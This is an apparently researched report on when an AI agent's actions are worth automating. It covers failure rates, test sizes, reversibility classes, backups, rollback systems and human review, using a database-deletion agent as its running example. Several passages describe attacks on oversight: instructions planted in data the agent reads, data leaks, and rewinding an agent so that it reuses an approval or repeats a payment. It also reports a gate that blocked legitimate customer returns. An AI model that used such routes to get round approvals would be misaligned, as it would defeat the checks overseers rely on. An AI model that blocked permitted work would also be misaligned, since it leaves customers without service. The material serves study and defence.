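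A model's consistency depends on the type of work. On the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% on one attempt and 44% on all eight, while GPT-6 Astra passed 44% and 13%. Astra was more consistent on the coding tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026). It earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5, although Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on more tasks (47, compared with 36). On such tasks, a programmer who checks several attempts would do better with Claude Opus 5.5, while an owner who runs the agent once and unattended would do better with Astra.

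### How many clean trials are enough

An owner who wants to know p for a particular action has to test that action. The best result a test can give is no failures at all, and a short calculation shows what such a result is worth. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

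(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, an owner who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Even with no severe violation in any of them, the 130 airline runs in the Princeton study could rule out only rates above about 2.3%.

Automation is worthwhile when p is below b / L, so an owner needs about 3 × L / b trials without a failure to test it. For the deletion agent in the test environment, where the benefit is $5 and the loss is $200, p has to be below one in 40, and 120 clean deletions are enough. On customer databases, p has to be below one in 40,000, so the test takes about 120,000 clean deletions, or 600 days at 200 deletions a day.

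An agent that is good enough will often fail this test. If its true p is one in 80,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of making 120,000 deletions without a mistake. An agent with a p of one in 400,000 would have a 74% chance. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the same confidence from 120,000 to about 190,000, but it does not prove the agent unfit.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the real work. Twenty runs of one task provide much less evidence than one run each of twenty different tasks, because an agent that passes a task once is likely to pass it again. A hundred thousand deletions on the same three tidy accounts would be weak evidence about a fourth account that ten teams have modified. The rule gives no assurance when an attacker chooses the inputs.

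### The limits of testing

Engineers faced a harder version of this problem when they put software into aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, or about once in ten billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

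They also examined reliability growth models, a shortcut that predicts a program's failure rate after further repairs from how the rate has fallen as programmers removed bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching the aircraft target would take 23 repairs, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

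Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes the acknowledgement in IEC 61508 that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that act rarely but are quick to test, and this exception matters for agents. If the system in their example received one input a day and a test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years. The deletion agent is closer to this case than to a flight computer. If a trial takes a minute and the owner runs 100 copies of the environment at once, 120,000 trials take 20 hours.

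Checking the results takes longer. Butler and Finelli note that somebody has to determine whether each answer was right. An engineer who spends two minutes on each of 120,000 deletions would need 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work. A program could do the checking where the right answer is known in advance, but the hard cases are databases that look idle but aren't. The owner would also need 120,000 realistic cases, and few companies have deleted that many databases.

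### Why an update restarts the count

A clean record applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. When a provider replaces the model, the new version may make fewer mistakes on average but still make some that the old one never made. The 120,000 earlier trials provide no information about these new mistakes. Pan and colleagues conclude that any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow calls for retesting the parts it affects, since evidence from the previous configuration may no longer hold.

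Hsu and colleagues turn this into a formal rule. Their reliability claim covers one deployment, defined by a named model version and its tools, credentials, settings and environment. The claim has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it sooner. Other changes require a partial retest or have no effect. Under such a scheme, the deletion agent would keep its record if someone renamed a report template, but would lose it if someone gave the agent credentials for a second cloud provider.

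Updates are a particular problem for owners who rely on live experience. If the provider changes the model every three months, an agent that makes 200 deletions a day completes about 18,000 between updates. Even if the agent makes no mistakes, the owner can conclude only that p is below about one in 6,000, and must start counting again after the next update. The owner can avoid restarting by keeping the old version running, but only if the provider still offers it and the owner's own systems do not change. A stored set of test cases is more durable than a live record because the owner can run it again after each update.

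### How errors accumulate over steps

So far each trial has been a single action, but an agent often takes many steps to complete an action. To delete a database, it may list the resources, look up the owner, check recent use, check which programs depend on the database, and then issue the command. If each of these five steps is right 99.9% of the time and any mistake leads to a wrong deletion, the chance of a wrong deletion is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, the figure in the running example.

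A tool is more likely to make an error on a longer task. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require getting each step right 99.99% of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Agents do correct some of their own mistakes, for example when a command returns an error message, so the true failure rate can be lower. It can also be higher, because an agent that misidentifies a database at the second step will check the wrong database at the third and fourth. Errors can also be related across agents. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If one such agent checks another and each errs 1% of the time, the chance that both err is probably higher than the one in 10,000 expected if their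 errors were independent.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has measured how their reliability falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to an agent, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the fitted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes for the 50% horizon and 27 minutes for the 80% horizon, which is less than a tenth as long.

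If the model had made errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The measured horizon was much shorter, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and the model failed some short ones. Task length alone is therefore not a safe guide to what an agent can do unattended.

METR attaches several caveats to these numbers. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs, and most of the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike much office work. METR has since revised its tasks and method. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models of 2026 have reached such values. Even the 80% horizon falls far short of the reliability the deletion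 agent needs. By the rule of three, showing 99% success at any one task length would take about 300 different tasks of that length without a failure.

### What better models would change

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current models are far from always being right on realistic tasks, and that two models with the same accuracy can still differ in whether their failures are predictable. They are responding to the objection that these problems are temporary because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They accept that a model that was always right would be perfectly consistent and could justifiably be fully confident.

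Some evidence supports the objection. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on finding the causes of faults, with three attempts per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved on only some attempts fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. In this comparison, the stronger model's main advantage was its reliability. The GAIA results point the other way, so the effect seems to vary with the task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, cautions against concluding from rising benchmark scores that accumulating errors are a solved problem, or from those errors that progress has stopped.

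If p does fall, expected losses fall in proportion, and the break-even severity b / p rises. For the deletion agent, it rises from $1,000 to $10,000 when p is 0.05%, and to $100,000 when p is 0.005%. Many actions that are now dangerous to automate would become useful to automate, but deleting customer databases, where a failure costs $200,000, would still be dangerous.

A better model would be more likely to pass the test but would need just as many clean trials, because the number required, 3 × L / b, depends on the loss and the benefit but not on p. If the owner also limits the probability of a ruinous loss to one in a million per deletion, the number rises to three million. A smaller loss shortens the test. Only 1,200 clean deletions would be needed if the owner could restore a deleted database, so that the mistake cost $2,000 instead of $200,000.

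## Whether the damage can be undone

A wrongly deleted customer database costs $200,000 only if it stays lost. If the owner keeps a tested backup, and an engineer can restore the database from it for $300, the expected loss falls from $1,000 to 0.005 × $300 = $1.50 per deletion. The agent makes as many mistakes as before, but the $5 benefit now exceeds the expected loss.

This calculation assumes that every restore works. If restores work with probability q, and a failed one leaves the owner with the full loss, the average severity is

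L = q × $300 + (1 − q) × $200,000

Automation is worthwhile as long as L is below the break-even severity of $1,000. This requires q to be above 199,000 / 199,700, or about 99.65%, so at most one restore in 285 can fail.

| Restores that work | Average loss per wrong deletion | Expected loss per deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300 | $1.50 |
| 99.9% | $500 | $2.50 |
| 99.65% | $1,000 | $5.00 |
| 99% | $2,300 | $11.50 |
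| 95% | $10,300 | $51.40 |

With a backup that works 99% of the time, the agent would still lose more than twice what it earns. By the rule of three, an owner needs about 860 test restores without a failure to show that a backup meets the 99.65% requirement. If the owner also wants the chance of losing more than $150,000 to be at most one in a million per deletion, restores need to work 99.98% of the time.

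Both percentages hold only if a wrong deletion does not make the backup more likely to fail. An agent whose credentials also open the backup store could destroy a database and its backup in the same run, so the owner should keep backups under credentials that the agent does not have.

Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects stored data, observes that people want backups only so that they can restore data. Google's teams therefore set targets for how soon data must be available again and practise meeting them. In Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss*, recovery includes bringing every service back up on the restored data, so checking that a backup file exists is not enough.

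### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are and suggests a policy for each class.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the action changes no outside state | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state, which works only if no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
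| R2 | Compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | No recovery is possible, as with disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act without approval |

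The deletion agent's actions could fall into all five classes. Listing resources is R0. Deleting an unused disk after saving a complete private copy is R1, and deleting a test copy that an engineer can rebuild for $200 is R2. Deleting a live customer database would be R4 without a good backup and R3 with one, because customers would still lose service.

An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and a tool that the classifier does not recognise counts as R4. The classifier rates each call as if it does what the agent requested, so the class does not reflect how often the agent requests the wrong thing.

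Exact restoration, which R1 requires, has three conditions:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand holds the complete earlier state.
2. Whoever took the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An out-of-date backup can fail the first condition. Google gives the example of a database export that takes 40 minutes, so restoring the latest one may lose up to 40 minutes of recent data. That matters for a database that records orders all day, but not for one that nobody has changed in months.

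*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action *a* as reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world unchanged. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action leads to an acceptable state. For example, an agent that books the wrong flight can compensate by cancelling it, but the traveller may have to pay a cancellation fee. Even when a refund is available, the owner has to decide what outcome is acceptable and how much loss to tolerate in reaching it.

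Disclosure fails the third condition. If an agent posts a customer list on a public page and deletes it a minute later, the page is restored, but anyone who read the list still knows what it contained. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message. Their rules let an owner lower the class of other actions for a documented reason, such as a confirmed backup, but never the class of a disclosure.

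The boundary is less clear when a notification is only a side effect. If an agent changes a shared calendar entry and the calendar automatically emails the guests, the class under Waghmare and Sufi's rules depends only on the change to the entry. A reviewer who also considered the emails would choose a higher class.

### The registry and its weaknesses

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They placed 62.1% of the tools in R0, 5.8% in R1, 3.4% in R2, 7.3% in R3 and 21.5% in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4. That share is compatible with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, because agents may call some tools far more often than others. The registry's ratings also reflect the broadest effect each tool can have, even if most calls do less.

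The protocol already lets developers attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data, can destroy data or reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes and compared them with the registry's classes for the 481 tools that had comparable hints. The classes differed for 118 tools (24.5%). The hint-based class was stricter for 85 of these and more lenient for 33.

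All 13 comparable R2 tools came out differently because no combination of hints can express compensation. Another ten tools have a read-only hint but are R4 in the registry. These differences could matter more in practice, because a company that relied on the hints would let agents use the tools without asking. The comparison cannot show which label is right.

The registry is a draft written with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of its entries and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings (50.7%) matched the registry's, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The check was not independent, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI proposed them.

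The disagreement was greatest for R1, the only class in which the suggested policy lets an agent change something without asking or drawing on a budget. Sufi reviewed all 31 tools labelled R1 in the draft, kept one in that class and rated the other 30 higher. An owner who used the draft labels to decide what an agent may change unattended would be relying on the least reliable labels.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where a gate based on the classes would have required approval. The runs came from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, and AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The gate required approval for every R2, R3 or R4 action. To guard against leaks, once the agent had read data, the gate also treated any action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination was on an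 approved list.

The researchers could link 29 of the successful attacks to a particular action. The table compares the gate with two simpler gates on these attacks and on 1,209 ordinary runs.

| When the gate asks | Requests in ordinary runs | Attack actions caught, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| By reversibility class, plus the leak rule | 1,904 | 29 |
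| The same, but treating web visits as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 |

The gate caught 11 more attack actions than one that requires approval for every write, but all 11 depend on treating a web visit as a possible leak. Without that assumption, the two gates performed almost identically. The classes did not reduce the number of approval requests either, probably because few changes qualify for R1. In the registry, 172 of the 203 tools that change anything are in R2 to R4, so requiring approval for those classes is close to requiring it for every write.

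A replay also cannot show what people would have done with the requests. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that the classes reduce harm in real use.

### Ways to make an action reversible

An owner can often make a failure less severe by changing the systems around the agent. One method is soft deletion, which hides an item and destroys it only after a waiting period. Google uses it as its first defence against accidental deletion. The deletion agent could cut off access to a database, and a separate program could erase the database later.

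The waiting period has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the mistake. If the only user of a database opens it at the end of each quarter, a 30-day period may expire before they notice it is gone, but 100 days would be long enough. In a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest cases involved damage that staff discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live. But a long waiting period delays the savings that make the deletion worth $5, since the owner keeps paying for storage. It can also conflict with a duty to erase personal data promptly.

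Snapshots and backups protect against changes as well as deletions. Google suggests keeping frequent snapshots for a few days and cheaper copies for longer. It warns that replication, which keeps several live copies identical, is no substitute for backups because it repeats a mistaken deletion on every copy. *Planarian* (2026) applies snapshots to agents, with software that can save, restore and branch both an agent's local files and the remote systems it has changed.

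Delayed execution holds back an action's effects until a person or a program has checked them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent edits a shadow copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task is complete, the software checks the changes and messages together, then releases or discards them.

Checking the whole task can catch harm from a sequence of individually harmless steps. Chen and colleagues tested their system, Cordon, on 45 tasks of their own that led to policy violations under ordinary execution. Cordon stopped all 45 before any harmful effect occurred, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. An outside test would be stronger evidence. Cordon also cannot take back a message once it has released it.

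A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. The deletion agent could list the databases it would delete, and an engineer or a program could check them against the list of paying customers. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, two previews of file edits left the files unchanged, as they should. But a preview can go out of date if someone starts using a database between the dry run and the deletion.

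Developers can prepare compensating transactions for work that spans several systems. They pair each step with another that makes up for it, and if the work fails halfway, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. An agent that has reserved a hotel and then a flight but cannot get a visa appointment would cancel the flight and then the hotel. Database researchers described this pattern, called a saga, in 1987.

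Few agent systems offer any form of rollback yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback method in only 27. Some of these restore only the agent's own memory, and methods for undoing outside effects such as payments or deletions are rarer still.

### How a restore can erase later work

Suppose an agent changes a shared document at 10:00, a colleague adds a paragraph at 10:20, and at 11:00 someone notices that the agent's change was wrong. Restoring the copy from 9:59 removes both the mistake and the colleague's paragraph.

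Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this situation with small text files and three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restored the whole file from a saved copy. The second did the same, but only if nobody had changed the file since. The third was a three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to tell the agent's change from later ones and removes only the agent's. Each combination gave the same result on all four test files.

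| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No undo; work kept | Agent's edit removed; work kept |
| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | No undo; work kept | No undo; work kept |

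Git, the version control system that most programmers use, had the same problem. It stores a project's history as a series of commits, and the registry's method of undoing a commit is to move the project back by one commit. When a colleague had committed something after the agent, this removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. The method also failed when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, because Git lost its record that a merge was in progress. The registry's R1 label for commits therefore holds only when the agent's commit is the most recent one and does not complete a merge.

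In the database tests, the agent created a table, a second user added a row, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that compared only those two states would have passed. When the agent has changed a value, a safer undo writes the old value back only if nobody has changed that row since. This kept the later work in every test, but the agent's mistake remained if someone had edited the same row.

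*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with agents that modify their own settings and tools. In each of 300 tasks, one change followed another, and the aim was to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot always failed because it also erased the second change. Restoring only the parts that the first change had affected succeeded in all 300 tasks when the second change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when it was in the same part, such as the same list. The paper's own method, in which a language model writes a recovery program for each change, succeeded in 243 and 131 tasks respectively.

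For the deletion agent, these results favour restoring the one deleted database over rolling back the whole server. If somebody has already created a replacement, the undo procedure should stop and ask before continuing. Neither group tested people and agents writing at the same time, which would make a safe undo harder.

### Checking for an undo while the agent runs

The registry assigns classes in advance, whereas *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that checks each action just before the agent takes it. A person first writes down, for every tool, which other tool reverses it or compensates for it. The gate then searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action.

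A step that restores the earlier state exactly scores w, the writer's confidence in the entry, which is at most 1. A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss is a fraction the writer assigns to what cannot be recovered. An irreversible step scores 0. The sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps, and the gate blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. With w = 0.9, a compensating step with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and passes, but one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72 and does not.

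Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom service tasks. It raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. With the gate, four of the six models scored higher on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Retail scores mostly fell, probably because the gate blocked returns and exchanges that customers had legitimately requested.

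Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for an undo. In a further test on one of these models, Kang and colleagues removed most types of entry, so that the gate refused almost every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, so a gate that refused every change would apparently have done as well. POLAR also never carries out the undo sequences it finds, so the experiments do not show whether they work.

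*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which arises when someone restores the agent itself. Many agent programs save checkpoints of the agent's state so that it can retry after an error. Restoring a checkpoint erases the agent's record of what it has done since, but the effects outside the agent remain.

In one example, an agent transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent pays Bob again. Banks guard against such repeats by checking whether a request carries a reference number they have already seen. A conventional program would send the same number again, but the agent generates a new one, so the bank treats the second request as a new payment. In ten trials with a simulated bank, every restore led to a duplicate payment, while ten runs without a restore produced none.

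Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let it reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. An employee can then rewind the agent to the moment before the deletion and direct it to delete another customer's data with the same approval. This worked in both trials in which the server did not record used approvals, and failed when the server recorded them.

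Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the agent would receive the earlier answer instead of repeating the action. If it differs, for example in the recipient, the software would block it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work.

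They tested the attacks but did not build this defence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be tricked by an attacker. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a later system that builds on the same idea.

POLAR checks an action beforehand and ACRFence prevents its repetition, so the two could work together. POLAR needs a person to maintain accurate entries for every tool, and if an entry omits an irreversible effect, its gate may allow a harmful action. ACRFence would avoid most of this work by relying on a model's judgement. Neither repairs damage, so the owner still needs backups and someone who can restore them.

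### Whether reversibility matters most

Kang and colleagues call an unrecoverable action the most hazardous failure of a tool-using agent, because one such mistake can wipe out hours of correct work and no later reasoning can repair it. The backup example gives this view some support, since restoring the database reduced the loss by more than 99%. But the $300 figure counts only the engineer's time, not what customers lose while they wait.

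In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted a large part of the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 615,000 members, according to PC Gamer's *Always keep backups*. No AI agent was responsible. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the company's operators had left a setting blank a year earlier, so the software gave the environment a one-year term and deleted it without warning when the term ended.

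The deletion was largely reversible but still did serious harm. It affected both of the fund's locations, as iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* reported, but backups survived, and staff from both companies worked around the clock for several days to restore the systems. The fund's online services were unavailable for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

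A reversal can also come too late to help. Google describes an email provider that had an outage of about a week and then announced that its users' messages were permanently lost. It recovered them several days later, but by then many users had set up new accounts elsewhere.

If every restore works, the severity of a reversible failure is

L = repair cost + harm per hour × hours until the repair

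Suppose the deleted database serves 400 firms, and each loses $20 for every hour without its records, or $8,000 an hour in total. If the restore takes one hour, the total loss is $8,300 and the expected loss is $41.50 per deletion, more than eight times the benefit. The owner would have to notice the mistake and restore the database within about five minutes of the deletion to keep the loss below the break-even severity of $1,000.

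Some changes are easy to reverse even though their consequences are not. An agent that opens a firewall to the whole internet can close it ten minutes later with one command, but someone may have copied customer records by then.

Many irreversible actions do little harm. Nobody can unsend an email that confirms a delivery date, but if the date is wrong, a second email usually fixes the problem. If a company treated every such email as seriously as the loss of a database, its staff would spend much of their time approving routine messages. Waghmare and Sufi therefore present their classes as a way to supplement an assessment of severity, not to replace it.

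Reversibility matters most when the permanent loss would be large, someone notices the failure quickly and little harm occurs before the repair. The same backup therefore helps more when an agent deletes an idle database than when it deletes one that customers are using, because nobody is relying on the idle database while it is being restored.

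## When human review lowers the risk

Backups limit the damage after a wrong deletion, whereas a reviewer can stop the deletion before it happens. Suppose an engineer checks every deletion the agent proposes. Each check takes two minutes and costs $4, and the engineer stops 80% of the wrong deletions. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops, and r is the cost of one review.

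The reviewer prevents a share c of the expected loss, p × L, so

review pays when p × c × L > r

and the expected loss that remains is p × (1 − c) × L.

| Per deletion | Test copy | Customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without review | $1.00 | $1,000 |
| Loss that review prevents | $0.80 | $800 |
| Cost of the review | $4.00 | $4 |
| Expected loss that remains | $0.20 | $200 |

Reviewing the deletion of test copies is a waste, because the owner spends $4 to save $0.80. On customer databases the review saves 200 times its cost, but it leaves an expected loss of $200 against a benefit of $5. Approval alone therefore does not make this action acceptable. With review, the rule for automating becomes

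automate when b > r + p × (1 − c) × L

For customer databases, a $4 review would have to catch 99.9% of wrong deletions. A half-hour investigation of each database might come close to that, but it would cost $60 to protect a $5 gain.

Review changes the highest acceptable severity from b / p to (b − r) / (p × (1 − c)), which is an increase only if r is less than c × b. In this example c × b is $4, and the engineer's review costs at least that much, so it makes no new deletions acceptable. A $1 review with the same catch rate would raise the limit from $1,000 to $4,000. Adding the $1 review to a backup that restores 99% of customer databases would cut the total cost per deletion from $11.50 to $3.30, below the $5 benefit. A company that could not survive a $200,000 loss would still face that loss once in every 100,000 deletions, ten times the limit of one in a million used earlier.

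### Approving each action or setting limits

An engineer who approves each deletion beforehand is "in the loop". A person is "on the loop" if they set limits in advance, watch the agent work and stop it if necessary. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls a set of pre-authorised actions an action envelope. For the deletion agent, the envelope might allow up to 50 deletions a day, only in the test environment, with a copy of each deleted resource kept for 100 days. The agent would need approval for any other deletion or be unable to perform it.

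When an agent acts within an envelope, a person checks a sample of its actions afterward. This works if the owner can still reverse a mistake when the person finds it. If the agent has permanently deleted data, the owner only learns what was lost. Requiring approval beforehand doesn't work for actions that cannot wait for a person. For example, a security agent that finds a computer sending customer records to a stranger has to disconnect that computer at once.

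If each review takes two minutes, approving 200 deletions a day takes six hours and 40 minutes, while checking a sample of ten takes 20 minutes. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, sampling within a well-chosen envelope will catch more errors than approving everything, because people who approve everything stop looking. He presents this as a hypothesis and has not tested it.

Owners can also reserve approval for the few actions that need it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much harm they could do. It forbids some, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, also asks for approval of high-stakes actions. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, say the main limit on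 running many agents in parallel is people's ability to oversee them. If 0.8% of the 200 daily deletions concern customer databases, an engineer who reviews only those sees about eight in a five-day week instead of 1,000.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The example assumes an 80% catch rate, but a reviewer's actual rate depends on the conditions of the work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It leads to errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction. An engineer who overlooks a customer database because the agent did not flag it makes an error of omission.

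Their case studies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology trace the problem to users, design and organisations. The case about users is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay alert. In the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky. People who know the product well can also stop paying attention. Weeks before the accident, Tesla's president had written that he kept missing exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls while Autopilot drove.

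Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts through a software update. US regulators opened an investigation into the updated system four months later. Kahn and colleagues compare Airbus and Boeing and conclude that an interface's design can mislead even highly trained pilots. Their military cases show that harm can result from favouring the machine's judgement, as the US Army did with the Patriot missile system, or the operator's, as the Navy did with the AEGIS combat system.

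Experience with a reliable system can lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. According to Ghanem, the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and training and instructions did little to prevent it. People became vigilant again when the system's reliability varied. Ghanem also cites Bainbridge's older observation that reliable automation leaves people with rare, difficult interventions they have had little practice in making.

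The agent's failure probability, p, and the share of its mistakes that a reviewer catches, c, can fall together. Suppose an engineer reviews 200 deletions a day, p is 0.5%, and c is 80%. The engineer sees one wrong deletion a day on average. Now suppose a better model reduces p to 0.1%, and the engineer, who now sees about one mistake a week, catches only 10% of them. The share of deletions that are wrong and get through falls only from 0.10% to 0.09%, even though the agent makes a fifth as many mistakes.

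*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest measurement of this problem with coding agents. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a command before the agent runs it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

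With a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing customer-database deletions would leave an expected loss of $864 per deletion instead of $200. But the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not harm anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than an engineer on a live system. Anthropic also used the results to promote a product that replaces manual approval. The decline during the session is harder to explain this way, because both conditions applied from the first prompt.

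In ordinary use, people seem to consider a single plan more carefully than a long series of commands. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although some of those rejections reflect preferences rather than errors.

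### Approvals and interruptions are not caught errors

Many companies can count how often people approve or interrupt an agent, so they can easily end up using these counts in place of the catch rate. In its February 2026 study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between the user's request and its next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

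Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught an error. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone or had changed their minds about what they wanted.

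The counts also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Suppose five out of 1,000 turns contain a serious mistake and the user interrupts 90 turns. Those 90 may include all five mistakes or none, so a user with a 9% interruption rate could be catching every serious mistake or missing them all. Experienced users may also take on harder work, which needs more correction whether or not they supervise it better.

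On Anthropic's public API, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these percentages as upper bounds because Claude made the classifications and sometimes mistook text written by a person for active supervision. Someone who typed a request and then left could count as involved without reviewing anything.

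Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its experiment with planted commands supports the conclusion. The data do not show that watching an agent and interrupting it works better than approving each action. Testing this would require planting errors in sessions where people supervise the agent this way and counting how many they stop.

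### When another model does the review

An AI model can review thousands of actions at low cost and without fatigue, but its errors may coincide with the agent's. Ghanem derives the size of this effect from a probability model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 for programs written by separate teams.

Let X be a situation that the agent meets in its work, such as a particular database to assess. Let f(X) be the probability that the agent's output is wrong in that situation, and m(X) the probability that the reviewer misses the error. If chance errors by the two are independent within any one situation, the probability that a wrong output gets through is the average of f(X) × m(X). By the definition of covariance, this is

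P(escape) = E[f(X)] × E[m(X)] + Cov(f(X), m(X))

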